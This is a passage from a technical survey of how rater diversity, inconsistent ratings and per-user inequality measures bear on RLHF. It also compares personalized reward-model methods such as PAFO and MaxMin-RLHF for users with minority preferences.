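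Raters' nationalities indicate whom a model will serve well only if people from the same group want similar things, the reward model learns what they want, and the generator then gives it to users like them. Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing the link between raters and users directly. They repeatedly drew a random panel of PRISM participants, chose the language model that the panel rated highest on average, and measured how well that choice suited other people.

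In the American sample, panels of 10 people were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a model that others rated poorly. Panels drawn from only one group also tended to choose models that were worse for people outside it. Panels of 100 White people appeared to make better choices for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but worse choices for people who were not White. A company that looked only at average satisfaction might therefore have preferred the all-White panel.

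Even the most popular model often wasn't a participant's first choice. When participants saw its answer beside those of three randomly chosen models, they rated it highest at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

This is good evidence that the choice of raters can affect other people. However, the panels chose among finished models, and training a new model on their ratings could have larger or smaller effects. Individual rankings are also noisy. The model mistral-7b gained seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Africa, but samples of 100 random participants also gave quite different rankings of the top ten models.

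Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models trained on some raters' preferences predicted other raters' preferences almost as well. They divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. But the contractors came from the same two companies and had passed the same screening test, so the result may not apply to people unlike them.

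To learn how well a model serves Bangladeshi users, a developer should ask them to rate its answers rather than count how many Bangladeshis rated its training data. Users with minority preferences are even harder to identify from demographics, because they can belong to any group.

### Three reasons to ask for ratings

Whether raters ought to be diverse depends on why a developer wants their judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles, which the paper calls extension, evidence and authority. The evidence can be about facts or about what a community thinks, and these lead to different reasons for diversity:

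| Role of the raters | Whom to hire | Reason for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| *Extension:* apply the developer's own judgment to more cases | People who judge as the developer would | None |
| *Evidence about facts:* help to establish what is true or harmful | People with relevant knowledge | People in different situations notice different harms |
| *Evidence about opinions:* help to estimate what a community thinks | A representative sample, or good judges of the community's views | An unrepresentative sample can give a wrong estimate |
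| *Authority:* help to decide how the model should behave | A random, representative sample | The raters' right to decide comes from representing everyone |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. They also used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a rough cutoff when hiring raters. On this view, it is fine for raters to resemble the developer, but the developer should not present their ratings as the public's views. But OpenAI asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitive speech they could recognize, which makes more sense if raters are meant to supply evidence. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat, because raters hired for agreeing with the developer are unlikely to reveal what the developer has missed.

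The roles also lead to different ways of handling the 60/40 split. If raters extend the developer's judgment, the developer can overrule the majority and choose caveats. If raters provide evidence about opinions, the split is the finding, and the reward model should preserve it. If raters have authority, a majority vote for direct answers may be legitimate, but Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when the losers have a chance to win on other issues. Users with minority preferences have less of a chance because they usually differ from the majority.

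Coyne would leave matters of style, such as an excited or neutral tone, mainly to the developer, because no fact settles them and the company owns the product. That may justify a company's choice of default, but it doesn't justify stopping users from changing it. All three roles also concern how a model should behave toward people in general, whereas PRISM participants who rated answers to their own questions gave evidence about what they individually wanted. Diversity among participants matters for learning what individual users want, because a developer can't easily learn to serve kinds of users whose ratings it has never seen.

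### People who disagree with themselves

Ratings are useful for personalization only if people have reasonably stable preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One participant who wrote "Hello" scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and 54. The researchers concluded that the raters had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14, perhaps depending on whether neutrality struck them as balanced or evasive.

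A person with stable preferences can still give unstable scores. PRISM participants scored several answers side by side, so a plain greeting may have scored lower when it appeared beside a warmer one. Someone can also use the scale differently each time but still rank the same answers in the same order, and reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers.

In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

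To measure how unreliable each rater was, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio:

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a topic / variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a topic as across topics. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Some flips may be due to chance, because the researchers simulated panels of only five raters per prompt. The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half.

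Filtering by the ratio may also remove careful raters. Requests on the same topic can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so someone who judges each request about weapons on its merits will give more varied ratings than someone who considers them all harmful. The filter would tend to remove the first person and keep the second. If so, some of the 18.6% would reflect the loss of more permissive raters, and a quality check would have removed a minority before any pooling. Demographics, ideology and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a company that checked only its raters' demographics would probably not notice.

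Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. For a more direct check, they recommend having each person rate 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. If the 40% of raters who choose caveats do so both times, a model that is always direct fails an identifiable group of people, but if they switch at random, there may be no such group.

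## Measuring inequality between individual users

Users with minority preferences can belong to any demographic group, so a comparison of group averages may miss them. An auditor can instead calculate an error rate for every user and measure how unequal the rates are. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) did this with measures economists developed to study incomes.

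The approach works only if the dataset records who made each choice. Gowaikar and colleagues point out that several well-known preference datasets, including WebGPT and ImageReward, lack this information.

### Five users, six measures

Suppose that a reward model predicts which of two pictures a user will prefer, and that its error rates for five users are 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.45. Gowaikar and colleagues' measures include:

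- *Mean error:* the average across users.
- *Worst-user error:* the largest error. Using it follows the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off members of society.
- *Maximum gap:* the largest error minus the smallest.
- *Gini coefficient:* the average difference between two users, divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when all users have the same error.
- *Atkinson index:* a measure with an adjustable setting, ε, that controls how much weight the lowest values get. When ε is 1, the index is 1 − (geometric mean / mean). When ε is infinite, it is 1 − (lowest value / mean).
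- *Kuznets ratio:* the total for the highest 20% of users divided by the total for the lowest 20%.

For n users with errors e₁ to eₙ, the Gini coefficient is

G = (sum of |eᵢ − eⱼ| over all i and j) / (2 × n² × mean error)

The differences between the ten possible pairs of users add up to 1.60. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so G is 3.20 / (2 × 25 × 0.20), or 0.32. The table also shows the result when the auditor uses each user's accuracy (1 minus their error) instead.

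| Measure | From errors | From accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Worst-served user | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Maximum gap | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Atkinson index, ε infinite | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Kuznets ratio | 4.5 | 1.6 |

The mean doesn't show that the model is wrong almost half the time for the fifth user. The worst-user error and the maximum gap do, but they depend on only one or two people. The Kuznets ratio leaves out everyone in the middle. The Gini coefficient uses everyone's error but doesn't show who is badly served. For example, errors of 0.09, 0.09, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.36 have nearly the same mean and Gini coefficient as the errors in the example, but two users are badly served instead of one.

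### Errors or accuracies

The Gini coefficient is four times as large for errors as for accuracies because the differences between users are the same but the mean error is a quarter of the mean accuracy. The two versions can also move in opposite directions. If everyone's error fell by 0.05, the Gini of the errors would rise from 0.32 to 0.43, while the Gini of the accuracies would fall from 0.080 to 0.075. A reported Gini is therefore almost impossible to interpret without knowing whether it measures errors or accuracies.

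The choice between accuracies and errors matters in a different way for the Atkinson index. Atkinson designed it for incomes, where the lowest values belong to the people who are worst off, as they do with accuracies. But the lowest errors belong to the best-served users, so a high ε applied to errors gives those users the most weight.

Gowaikar and colleagues measured inequality in accuracy on two of their datasets and in squared error on the third. They report a Gini coefficient of 0.14 in one accuracy test and one squared-error test, but the matching figures do not mean that the models were equally uneven across users.

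### Pictures, streets and jokes

Pick-a-Pic is a collection of choices between two AI-generated pictures, made by the people who wrote the prompts. Gowaikar and colleagues compared two models on it. CLIP is a general model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and PickScore is a version that its developers trained further on Pick-a-Pic choices in 2023. The table covers users whose choices also appear in the training data:

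| Users tested | Model | Mean accuracy | Maximum gap | Standard deviation | Gini of accuracies | Kuznets ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | CLIP | 46.9% | 100 points | 29.1 points | 0.18 | 28.1 |
| All | PickScore | 60.0% | 100 points | 29.3 points | 0.14 | 8.1 |
| More than 20 test choices | CLIP | 51.3% | 92 points | 20.1 points | 0.11 | 3.5 |
| More than 20 test choices | PickScore | 65.4% | 92 points | 18.5 points | 0.08 | 2.4 |

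Excluding users who made few test choices removes much of the inequality. A user with a single test choice can score only 0% or 100%, so two such users can produce the maximum gap of 100 points.

PickScore is on average 14 points more accurate than CLIP, and its accuracies have a lower Gini, but its errors are more concentrated on some users. The Gini of the errors equals the Gini of the accuracies times mean accuracy, divided by mean error. In the last two rows, it is about 0.12 for CLIP and 0.15 for PickScore. By that measure, training on people's pooled choices made the model less equal.

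The published Gini values also appear to be about half what they should be. For roughly bell-shaped data, the Gini is about 0.56 times the standard deviation divided by the mean, which gives 0.16 for PickScore in the last row instead of 0.08. Counting each pair of users once instead of twice would explain this. That error would halve every value, so comparisons between the models would still hold.

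In the second dataset, 22 people in Montreal compared street views on 35 criteria, such as how inviting or oppressive a place looked. Gowaikar and colleagues tried five ways to reduce inequality. Three rescaled each person's scores, because some people use extreme scores more than others. The fourth changed the training penalty to keep predictions from clustering near zero, and the fifth gave the model a learned code for each user.

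None of the five methods clearly helped. Mean accuracy ranged from 50.2% to 52.0% across the methods, and the Gini of the accuracies was about 0.01. In an earlier version of the paper, Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues (2024) explain that they trained each model five times, and the results varied more between runs than between methods. They give no results for a model that used none of the methods. The low Gini is also not a sign of success, because the models were barely more accurate than random guessing, which would be equally inaccurate for every user.

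For the third dataset, Jester, the researchers chose 1,000 people with very different tastes who had each rated the same 100 jokes. The model saw only the joke, so it predicted the same rating for everyone.

| How the researchers rescaled the ratings | Mean squared error | Maximum gap | Gini of errors | Kuznets ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 4.8 |
| Min-max | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 4.8 |
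| Mehestan | 0.89 | 2.19 | 0.10 | 2.8 |

Mehestan scaling uses everyone's votes to put people's ratings on a common scale. Gowaikar and colleagues suggest that it may make the model fairer, since it lowered the Gini and the Kuznets ratio. But the mean error more than tripled and the maximum gap nearly tripled. The Gini fell only because the mean grew faster than the differences between users, which looks more like reducing inequality by serving everyone worse than like serving anyone better. Rescaling also changes the units of the errors, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

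They also found that over ten rounds of training on the jokes, the mean error fell while the Gini and the worst-user error rose, all by a few percent. The rise in worst-user error is the stronger evidence of a trade-off, since a fall in the mean can by itself raise the Gini of errors.

### How chance makes equal users look unequal

Even if a model served everyone equally well, their measured scores would differ, because each person makes a limited number of test comparisons. If a user's true accuracy is p and they make n comparisons, the standard error of their measured accuracy is

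√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a user with a true accuracy of 0.80 measured over 30 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.07, so roughly 95% of such users would score between 0.66 and 0.94. Among 100 of them, the maximum gap would typically be about 0.36, and the Gini coefficient of their error rates about 0.2. The maximum gap in the five-user example was 0.35, and a gap of that size can appear among 100 users without any real inequality.

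In one case, this kind of noise made careful raters look unreliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) scored the reliability of each rater in a preference dataset and found that most raters with extremely low scores had rated very few examples.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that chance inflates every measure of inequality they examined, including the maximum gap and the variance (the square of the standard deviation). They studied groups, but the same mathematics applies to individual users:

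expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

An auditor can therefore estimate the noise and subtract it. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical accuracy and 50 observations each. The uncorrected variance was always too high, while the corrected estimates centered on zero, the true value.

This correction suggests that much of PickScore's inequality is real. For users with 20 comparisons and 65% accuracy, the standard error is about 11 points. The measured standard deviation is 18.5 points, so subtracting the error variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 15 points. However, Pick-a-Pic has about 14 comparisons per prompt, so a user's 20 comparisons may come from only one or two prompts. PickScore may be less accurate for some users because they wrote a difficult prompt, not because they have unusual taste.

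In Montreal, by contrast, chance could explain all of the inequality. Each participant made at least 500 comparisons, and a test on 500 comparisons would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The measured standard deviations were smaller than that, at 1.7 to 2.1 points. If participants judged each pair on several criteria, the noise would be smaller and some of the differences could be real.

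### Separating real differences from noise

The simplest remedy is to collect more data per user, but reducing the standard error from 0.07 to 0.02 takes 400 comparisons per user instead of 30. Excluding users with few comparisons takes less work, but it leaves out people who use a product only occasionally, and they may be among the worst served.

*Partial pooling* keeps these users but moves each person's score toward the average, by a larger amount if the score is less certain. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, build on a standard version:

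pooled score = w × the user's own score + (1 − w) × the average score

w = true variance between users / (true variance between users + noise variance)

Suppose users' true accuracies average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and one user scores 0.55 on 30 comparisons. Then w is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0053), or about 0.65, and the pooled score is 0.64, which is still well below average but closer to it than the raw score.

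Kawano and colleagues tested pooling on categories of tasks and conversations, not on users. On 34 types of benchmark question, moving scores toward a common average barely made them more accurate. Most of the improvement came from adding other information, such as how earlier models had done on the same questions. For the chatbot ratings in PRISM, in the quarter of categories that started with the widest error margins, combining pooling with such information cut the average width of those margins from 15 to 7 points on a 100-point scale.

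Pooling could hide the users an auditor is looking for. A user with minority preferences who made only a few comparisons would get a score close to the average, however badly the model served them. Pooled scores also vary less across users than the model's true accuracy does, so a Gini coefficient calculated from them will be too low.

The auditor can avoid this problem by simulating a baseline with no gap between users. The simulation gives every user the same accuracy, keeps each person's actual number of comparisons, and generates right and wrong predictions at random. The auditor runs it a thousand times and calculates the Gini each time. If the real Gini is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

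*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 89,000 votes by real users of Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Votes cast in the same language agreed with one another much more than random groups of votes did, so the differences between languages are probably not just noise. The paper could not compare individuals because the data do not identify the voters.

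### Chatbot rankings for 115 people

Votes from 2023, when the site was called Chatbot Arena, do identify individual voters. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used these votes to rank 20 chatbots separately for each of the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times, then measured how closely each person's ranking matched the ranking from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 when they used Elo, a rating system from chess, and 0.04 when they used the Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that overall rankings fail to capture most people's preferences.

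The evidence is weaker than it sounds because each person's ratings are noisy. These people entered an average of 59 prompts each. With one vote per prompt, each of the 20 chatbots would appear only about six times in a person's votes, so the standard error of its rating would be at least about 140 Elo points. If the chatbots' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points, even people who agreed completely would get rankings that correlated only about 0.6 with the true ranking. The Elo correlation of 0.43 is not far below that.

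The difference between the two methods also suggests noise. The Bradley-Terry model can give an extreme score to a chatbot that won or lost all of its few comparisons, while Elo starts every chatbot at the same rating and changes it by at most 32 points per vote. Gârbacea and colleagues argue instead that Elo smooths away real differences in taste.

The study tested whether the correlations differed from zero. It would be more useful to compare them with the correlations that shared preferences would produce. Another good test would be to split each person's votes in half and make a ranking from each half. If a person's two rankings matched no better than the rankings of two different people, the study would have found no evidence of personal taste.

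The researchers found that a person's topics and writing style helped predict their ratings, which would be impossible if the ratings were pure noise. The Elo predictions had 35% less error than using the average rating. However, the researchers measured this on only 18 people and used the same 18 to choose the design of their prediction model, which probably made the model look more accurate than it was.

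### Permission requests on a phone

*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence of real differences. The researchers collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people about whether to let phone apps use their camera, location, contacts and so on. They then had language models make the same decisions, first without any information about the user.

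| Model | Information about the user | Median agreement | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 67% | 38% | 90% | 10 points |
| GPT-4o | Privacy statement | 72% | 22% | 100% | 14 points |
| Mistral Medium 3 | None | 71% | 27% | 91% | 14 points |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Privacy statement | 72% | 17% | 100% | 16 points |

With about 48 decisions per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points. Subtracting this noise leaves real differences of roughly 8 points for GPT-4o and 12 for Mistral when the models knew nothing about the user. Among 307 equal users, chance could plausibly produce a high of 90%, but a low of 38% would be very unlikely.

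Without information about the user, the models' decisions reflected a general idea of what is reasonable. For the person at 27%, Mistral would have done better by reversing every answer, which suggests its default was the opposite of what this person wanted.

The privacy statement, a short description of the user's preferences in their own words, raised agreement with GPT-4o by 4 points on average. The effects on individuals ranged from a gain of 55 points to a loss of 33, which increased inequality between users. Very privacy-conscious people gained disproportionately, so the greater inequality does not mean that people with unusual preferences lost out.

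A model's disagreement with a user's first decision is not always an error. When participants saw cases where the personalized GPT-4o had disagreed with them about whether to allow a request, they accepted the model's decision 49% of the time. They did so more often when the model had been stricter than they were (60%) than when it had been more permissive (27%). Some may have noticed their own mistake, and others may have found the model's explanation persuasive.

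### Who gets the worst predictions

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, which tested 15 methods of predicting individuals' ratings of texts on 46 datasets. The methods did worse for people who often disagreed with others. On a 100-point scale, one standard deviation more disagreement would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25. People who had rated fewer texts did not get significantly worse predictions (p = 0.16), and Gowaikar and colleagues likewise found no clear link between accuracy and the number of training examples from a Pick-a-Pic user.

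This suggests that collecting more ratings from everyone may not help minority-preference users much, though Lowmanstone and colleagues did not test this by adding or removing data. Some people who disagree with others may just be inconsistent, and no model can predict random answers.

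## Reward models for users with uncommon preferences

A personalized reward model could rank answers differently for people who usually disagree with the majority, but whether it does depends heavily on its design. In simulations, the best designs remove half to nine-tenths of the accuracy gap between users with minority preferences and everyone else, while other designs widen it. There is much less evidence that real users benefit.

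### Ways to personalize a reward model

An ordinary reward model scores an answer from the prompt and the answer alone. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared six ways of adding the user:

- *One model per user:* The developer trains a separate reward model on each person's choices. Other people's tastes can't outweigh theirs, but the model can't learn from similar people either.
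- *User label:* One model serves everyone, and the prompt begins with the user's ID.
- *Learned user code:* Each user gets a list of numbers, which training adjusts along with the model.
- *Latent variable:* A network called an encoder compresses a user's past choices into a few numbers, and the reward model uses these to score answers. The version tested is variational preference learning (VPL).
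- *Few-shot group model:* An add-on network practices on many users, predicting some of each person's choices from a handful of others. It can then do the same for a newcomer. The version tested is group preference optimization (GPO).
- *Retrieval:* A language model sees the user's three past choices on the most similar prompts and predicts the next one, without further training.

The learned user code balances individual and shared tastes. For each recorded choice, the training penalty is

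−α × log(probability of the choice with the user's code) − (1 − α) × log(probability of the choice with a generic code)

A higher α puts more weight on the individual. The generic code lets the model learn what most people like, which it can use to predict the preferences of a user with few recorded choices.

### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues also tested an off-the-shelf reward model and an ordinary one trained on everyone's choices, for a total of eight methods. Only one of their three datasets, TL;DR, records choices by real people. Its five hired annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. In P-SOUPS, simulated users have opposite tastes in expertise, detail and style. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for eight users.

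They call someone a minority user if the majority vote matches that person's choices less than 50% of the time. By this strict definition, neither TL;DR nor P-SOUPS has any minority users, and Personal-LLM has one, at 33%. The table shows accuracy with the most training data, and separately for that one user:

| Method | TL;DR | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | Minority user in Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
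| Off-the-shelf model | 65% | 51% | 62% | 40% |
| Ordinary model | 64% | 49% | 74% | 35% |
| User label | 61% | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| One model per user | 62% | 80% | 86% | 71% |
| Learned user code | 68% | 86% | 88% | 57% |
| Latent variable (VPL) | 64% | 62% | 74% | 35% |
| Few-shot group model (GPO) | 59% | 51% | 81% | 81% |
| Retrieval | 49% | 48% | 51% | 60% |

The last column seems to come from runs with less training data, because several methods' averages across the eight users are lower than the Personal-LLM figures beside them.

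Personalization helped most where users disagreed most. On P-SOUPS, opposite preferences cancel out, so the ordinary reward model performs near chance, while the model with a learned user code reaches 86% accuracy. The TL;DR annotators mostly agreed with one another, and the best method gained only four points over the ordinary model.

The learned user code had the highest average on every dataset, but it served the minority user worse than a separate model did. GPO did best for that user but fell below 50% for two of the other seven. It also adapted quickly to new users, reaching 83% with 30 choices per person, compared with 74% for the ordinary model. VPL's accuracy matches the ordinary model's to the percentage point for all eight users, so either VPL did not use the information about them or the table contains a copying error.

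Testing one simulated user can't show which method is best for users with minority preferences in general. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested more such users.

### When the model picks what the user rejected

Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 users from a version of Personal-LLM. They defined the minority as the 15 users whose choices the others shared least. They simulated another 500 users from DSP, a dataset with answers to each prompt in five styles. Each of these users always prefers one style. Academic answers are the choice of 60% of users, business answers of 25%, and literary, entertaining and plain answers of 5% each. The last three groups are the minority.

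Every user had 20 choices for training. The table shows accuracy on separate test choices:

| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Latent variable (VPL) | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Few-shot group model (GPO) | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Learned user code | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
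| Learned user code with reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

In 69 of every 100 pairs, a reward model with 31% accuracy gives the higher score to the answer the user rejected. Random guessing would do this only half the time. A generator trained on these scores will tend to move away from what the user likes, which is worse than having no reward model.

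A model could score about this low on DSP by always ranking academic answers first and business answers second, whoever is asking. The test pairs a minority user's favorite style with one of the other four, chosen at random. Half the time the alternative is academic or business, and the model ranks the favorite lower. Otherwise the alternative is another minority style, and the model ranks the favorite higher in half of these pairs, averaged across the three minority styles. Its accuracy is therefore 25%, not far below the ordinary model's 31%, so the ordinary model's errors look like drift toward the majority's favorite styles.

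The ordinary model is not misaligned with these users under the Codex test, because it receives no information that distinguishes them from other users. The developer made that choice by training one set of scores for everybody. This explanation is weaker for VPL and GPO, which receive information about the user and still do no better. The learned user code reached 70% with the same 20 choices per user, so those choices contained enough information to do much better.

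GPO scored 34% on Personal-LLM but 81% for the minority user in the earlier study. The difference may be because Dong and colleagues had only eight users and many times more choices from each.

### How PAFO combines several models into one

PAFO, short for Pareto fairness optimization, starts from a reward model with a learned code for each user and examples of answers the user liked. Zhao and colleagues built theirs on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. Training has four steps:

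1. Train the model on everyone's choices. Most of these come from the majority, so the result serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Copy it and train the copy further on choices from a minority group, which produces a specialist for that group.
3. For each recorded choice, use the specialist for that user's group as the teacher. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the teacher's two scores into a probability that the user would choose the answer they did.
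4. Start a new model, the student, as a copy of a minority specialist. Train it on everyone's choices to match both the choices and the teachers' probabilities.

The last step is a form of *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of others. The student's penalty is

α × (penalty for the recorded choice) + (1 − α) × (mismatch with the teacher's probability)

If the teacher scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, it gives the chosen answer an 88% probability of being preferred. A student at 50% should then move toward 88%, whereas training on the recorded choice alone would push it toward 100%. The student thus learns from the teacher how strongly someone like this user would prefer the answer.

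PAFO uses group labels only during training. The student model infers a user's taste from their learned code and past choices, so a company doesn't need to know which group a customer belongs to. But a new customer has no learned code, and Zhao and colleagues tested PAFO on the same users it was trained on.

In one DSP example, a user with literary tastes asks for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt. The two candidate responses are a rhyming poem and a plain numbered list. The model with a learned user code scores the poem 3.77 points below the list, which implies a 2% chance that this user would choose the poem. PAFO scores the poem 0.66 points above the list, which implies a 66% chance.

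Accuracy depends on choosing the teacher by group. When the general model was the teacher for every user's choices, minority accuracy stayed near 70% on both datasets. A minority specialist without the distillation step reached 87% minority accuracy on Personal-LLM and 83% on DSP, but its majority accuracy fell to 74% and 49%, respectively.

Most of PAFO's improvement over the ordinary model comes from the design it builds on. The learned user code alone accounts for about 14 of the 18 points that minority users gained on Personal-LLM and 38 of the 43 points on DSP. The specialists and distillation add about five points on each dataset.

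### Whether the majority pays for the improvement

Zhao and colleagues aim for a *Pareto improvement*, in which at least one group gains and no group loses. On DSP, PAFO's majority accuracy is 78.72%, compared with 78.76% for the ordinary model and 78.40% for the learned user code. PAFO gets about four fewer predictions right than the ordinary model out of 8,500, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The majority appears to have kept its accuracy on DSP, but there is no evidence that it gained over the ordinary model.

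That is an average for the group and may not hold for each person in it. The DSP majority combines people who like academic answers with people who like business answers, so a gain for one style could hide a loss for the other. PAFO also had the lowest Gini coefficient of user accuracies on both datasets, but accuracy can become more equal overall while falling for some users. The mathematical argument for PAFO doesn't rule out such losses either. It assumes that each specialist is at least as confident in a user's actual choice as the student is, and it leaves an error term that could be large.

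Minority users also remain worse served than majority users. The gap is 16 points on Personal-LLM, down from 31, and 4 points on DSP, down from 47. The specialists' results suggest that a model of this size could predict minority users' choices 8 to 12 points better than PAFO does.

*Reweighting* is a simpler alternative that multiplies the training penalty for minority users' choices. On Personal-LLM, its number of correct predictions for minority users was within five of PAFO's, out of 300. On DSP, it lowered majority accuracy by about two points compared with the learned user code alone. But Zhao and colleagues tried only weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. With 15% of users in the minority, the weight would have to be about 5.7 (85/15) to give both groups equal influence on training. Heavier weights might have helped the minority and hurt the majority more, so the comparison doesn't show how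 well reweighting can do.

### Training for the worst-served group

Reweighting and PAFO change the reward model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, also change how the developer trains the generator. They first prove that a single reward model, trained on pooled choices, must misfit any sufficiently distinctive group. If η is the group's share of the data, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are and D limits the size of the features the model uses, then

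mismatch ≥ ε × (1 − η) / (4 × D)

The minimum mismatch is therefore larger for smaller and more unusual groups. More data of the same mix won't reduce it.

Their method sorts raters into groups by their choices and learns a reward model for each group. It then trains one generator to maximize

the lowest, across groups, of (average reward for the group − β × change from the original generator)

This *max-min objective* follows the same principle as judging a model by its worst-served user. It does not personalize anything, because every user gets the same generator.

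How well a model can protect a minority's preferences depends on whether one answer can satisfy everyone. In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced very positive reviews without regard to length. A short positive review would satisfy both groups, so protecting the minority need not make the reviews much worse for the majority.

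In Gârbacea's example, 60% of users prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats, so no single answer pleases both groups. The max-min solution is to answer directly half the time and add caveats the other half, which helps the minority but makes the majority worse off.

The objective also requires comparing rewards between groups. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores would not change how well they fit that group's choices, but it could change which group appears worst off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) avoids this problem by restricting the form of the reward models.

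They also repeated the film-review experiment with minorities that supplied between 1% and 20% of the data. With MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's scores came close to the majority's only when the minority supplied about 20%. The method learns each group's reward model separately, so the model's error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data from that group. If there are 10,000 recorded choices and the minority supplied 1% of them, its model is trained on only 100, and the error is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000.

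Their alternative learns a set of features from everyone's choices and gives each group its own mix of them. It won up to 20% more comparisons than MaxMin-RLHF. This should work when groups value many of the same things in different proportions. It will help less if a group cares about something that nobody else's choices reveal.

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and change how the generator learns from its scores. One common training method has the generator write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the average of the batch. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, compare each answer with the usual score for users of that type instead:

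advantage = (reward − the group's past average) / the group's past standard deviation

If answers for one group typically score 0.3, an answer that scores 0.4 counts as good even when the rest of the batch also scored 0.4. Scoring answers this way raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8% in a test of choosing which of four films a person watched next. Those figures are averages over all users, so they don't show whether accuracy improved for people with rare tastes.

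### When users are different enough to learn from

Several of these methods rely on features shared between users. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves when a model can learn such features from people's choices. In the theorem, each user's reward is a weighted sum:

reward for user i = λᵢ₁ × (feature 1) + λᵢ₂ × (feature 2) + …

The features are the same for everyone, and the weights λ differ. The model sees only choices and must learn both.

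Suppose that the features are brevity and humor. If one user has weights (1, 1) and another (2, 2), both value the features in equal proportion. Their choices depend only on the sum of brevity and humor and can't reveal which feature is which. If the second user's weights are (1, 0) instead, comparing the two users' choices separates humor from brevity. In general, it is enough that the matrix

G = average over users of λᵢλᵢᵀ

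has full rank, meaning that users' weights together cover every feature. The exact condition is weaker, because features that could never change anyone's best answer don't need to be covered.

When the condition holds, a simple learner's total loss from giving second-best answers stays bounded, however long people use it. The number of recorded choices needed to bring the expected loss below ε grows with log(1/ε), so each halving of the loss takes about the same number of extra choices. When the condition fails, the total loss of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

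The theorem gives developers a reason unrelated to fairness to include users with minority preferences. These users' choices can reveal features that the majority's choices don't separate, which may improve the model for others.

The guarantee is weaker for users with minority preferences. The matrix can have full rank even if one user in a thousand supplies all the information about humor, but the model may then take a very long time to learn humor preferences. The loss is also averaged over users, so a rare user's bad answers have little effect on it. Kang also assumes that each user's best answer is better than the runner-up by a clear margin. The supporting evidence comes from simulations. In the main experiment, with ten users and 400,000 rounds, losses stopped accumulating early.

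### What simulated users leave out

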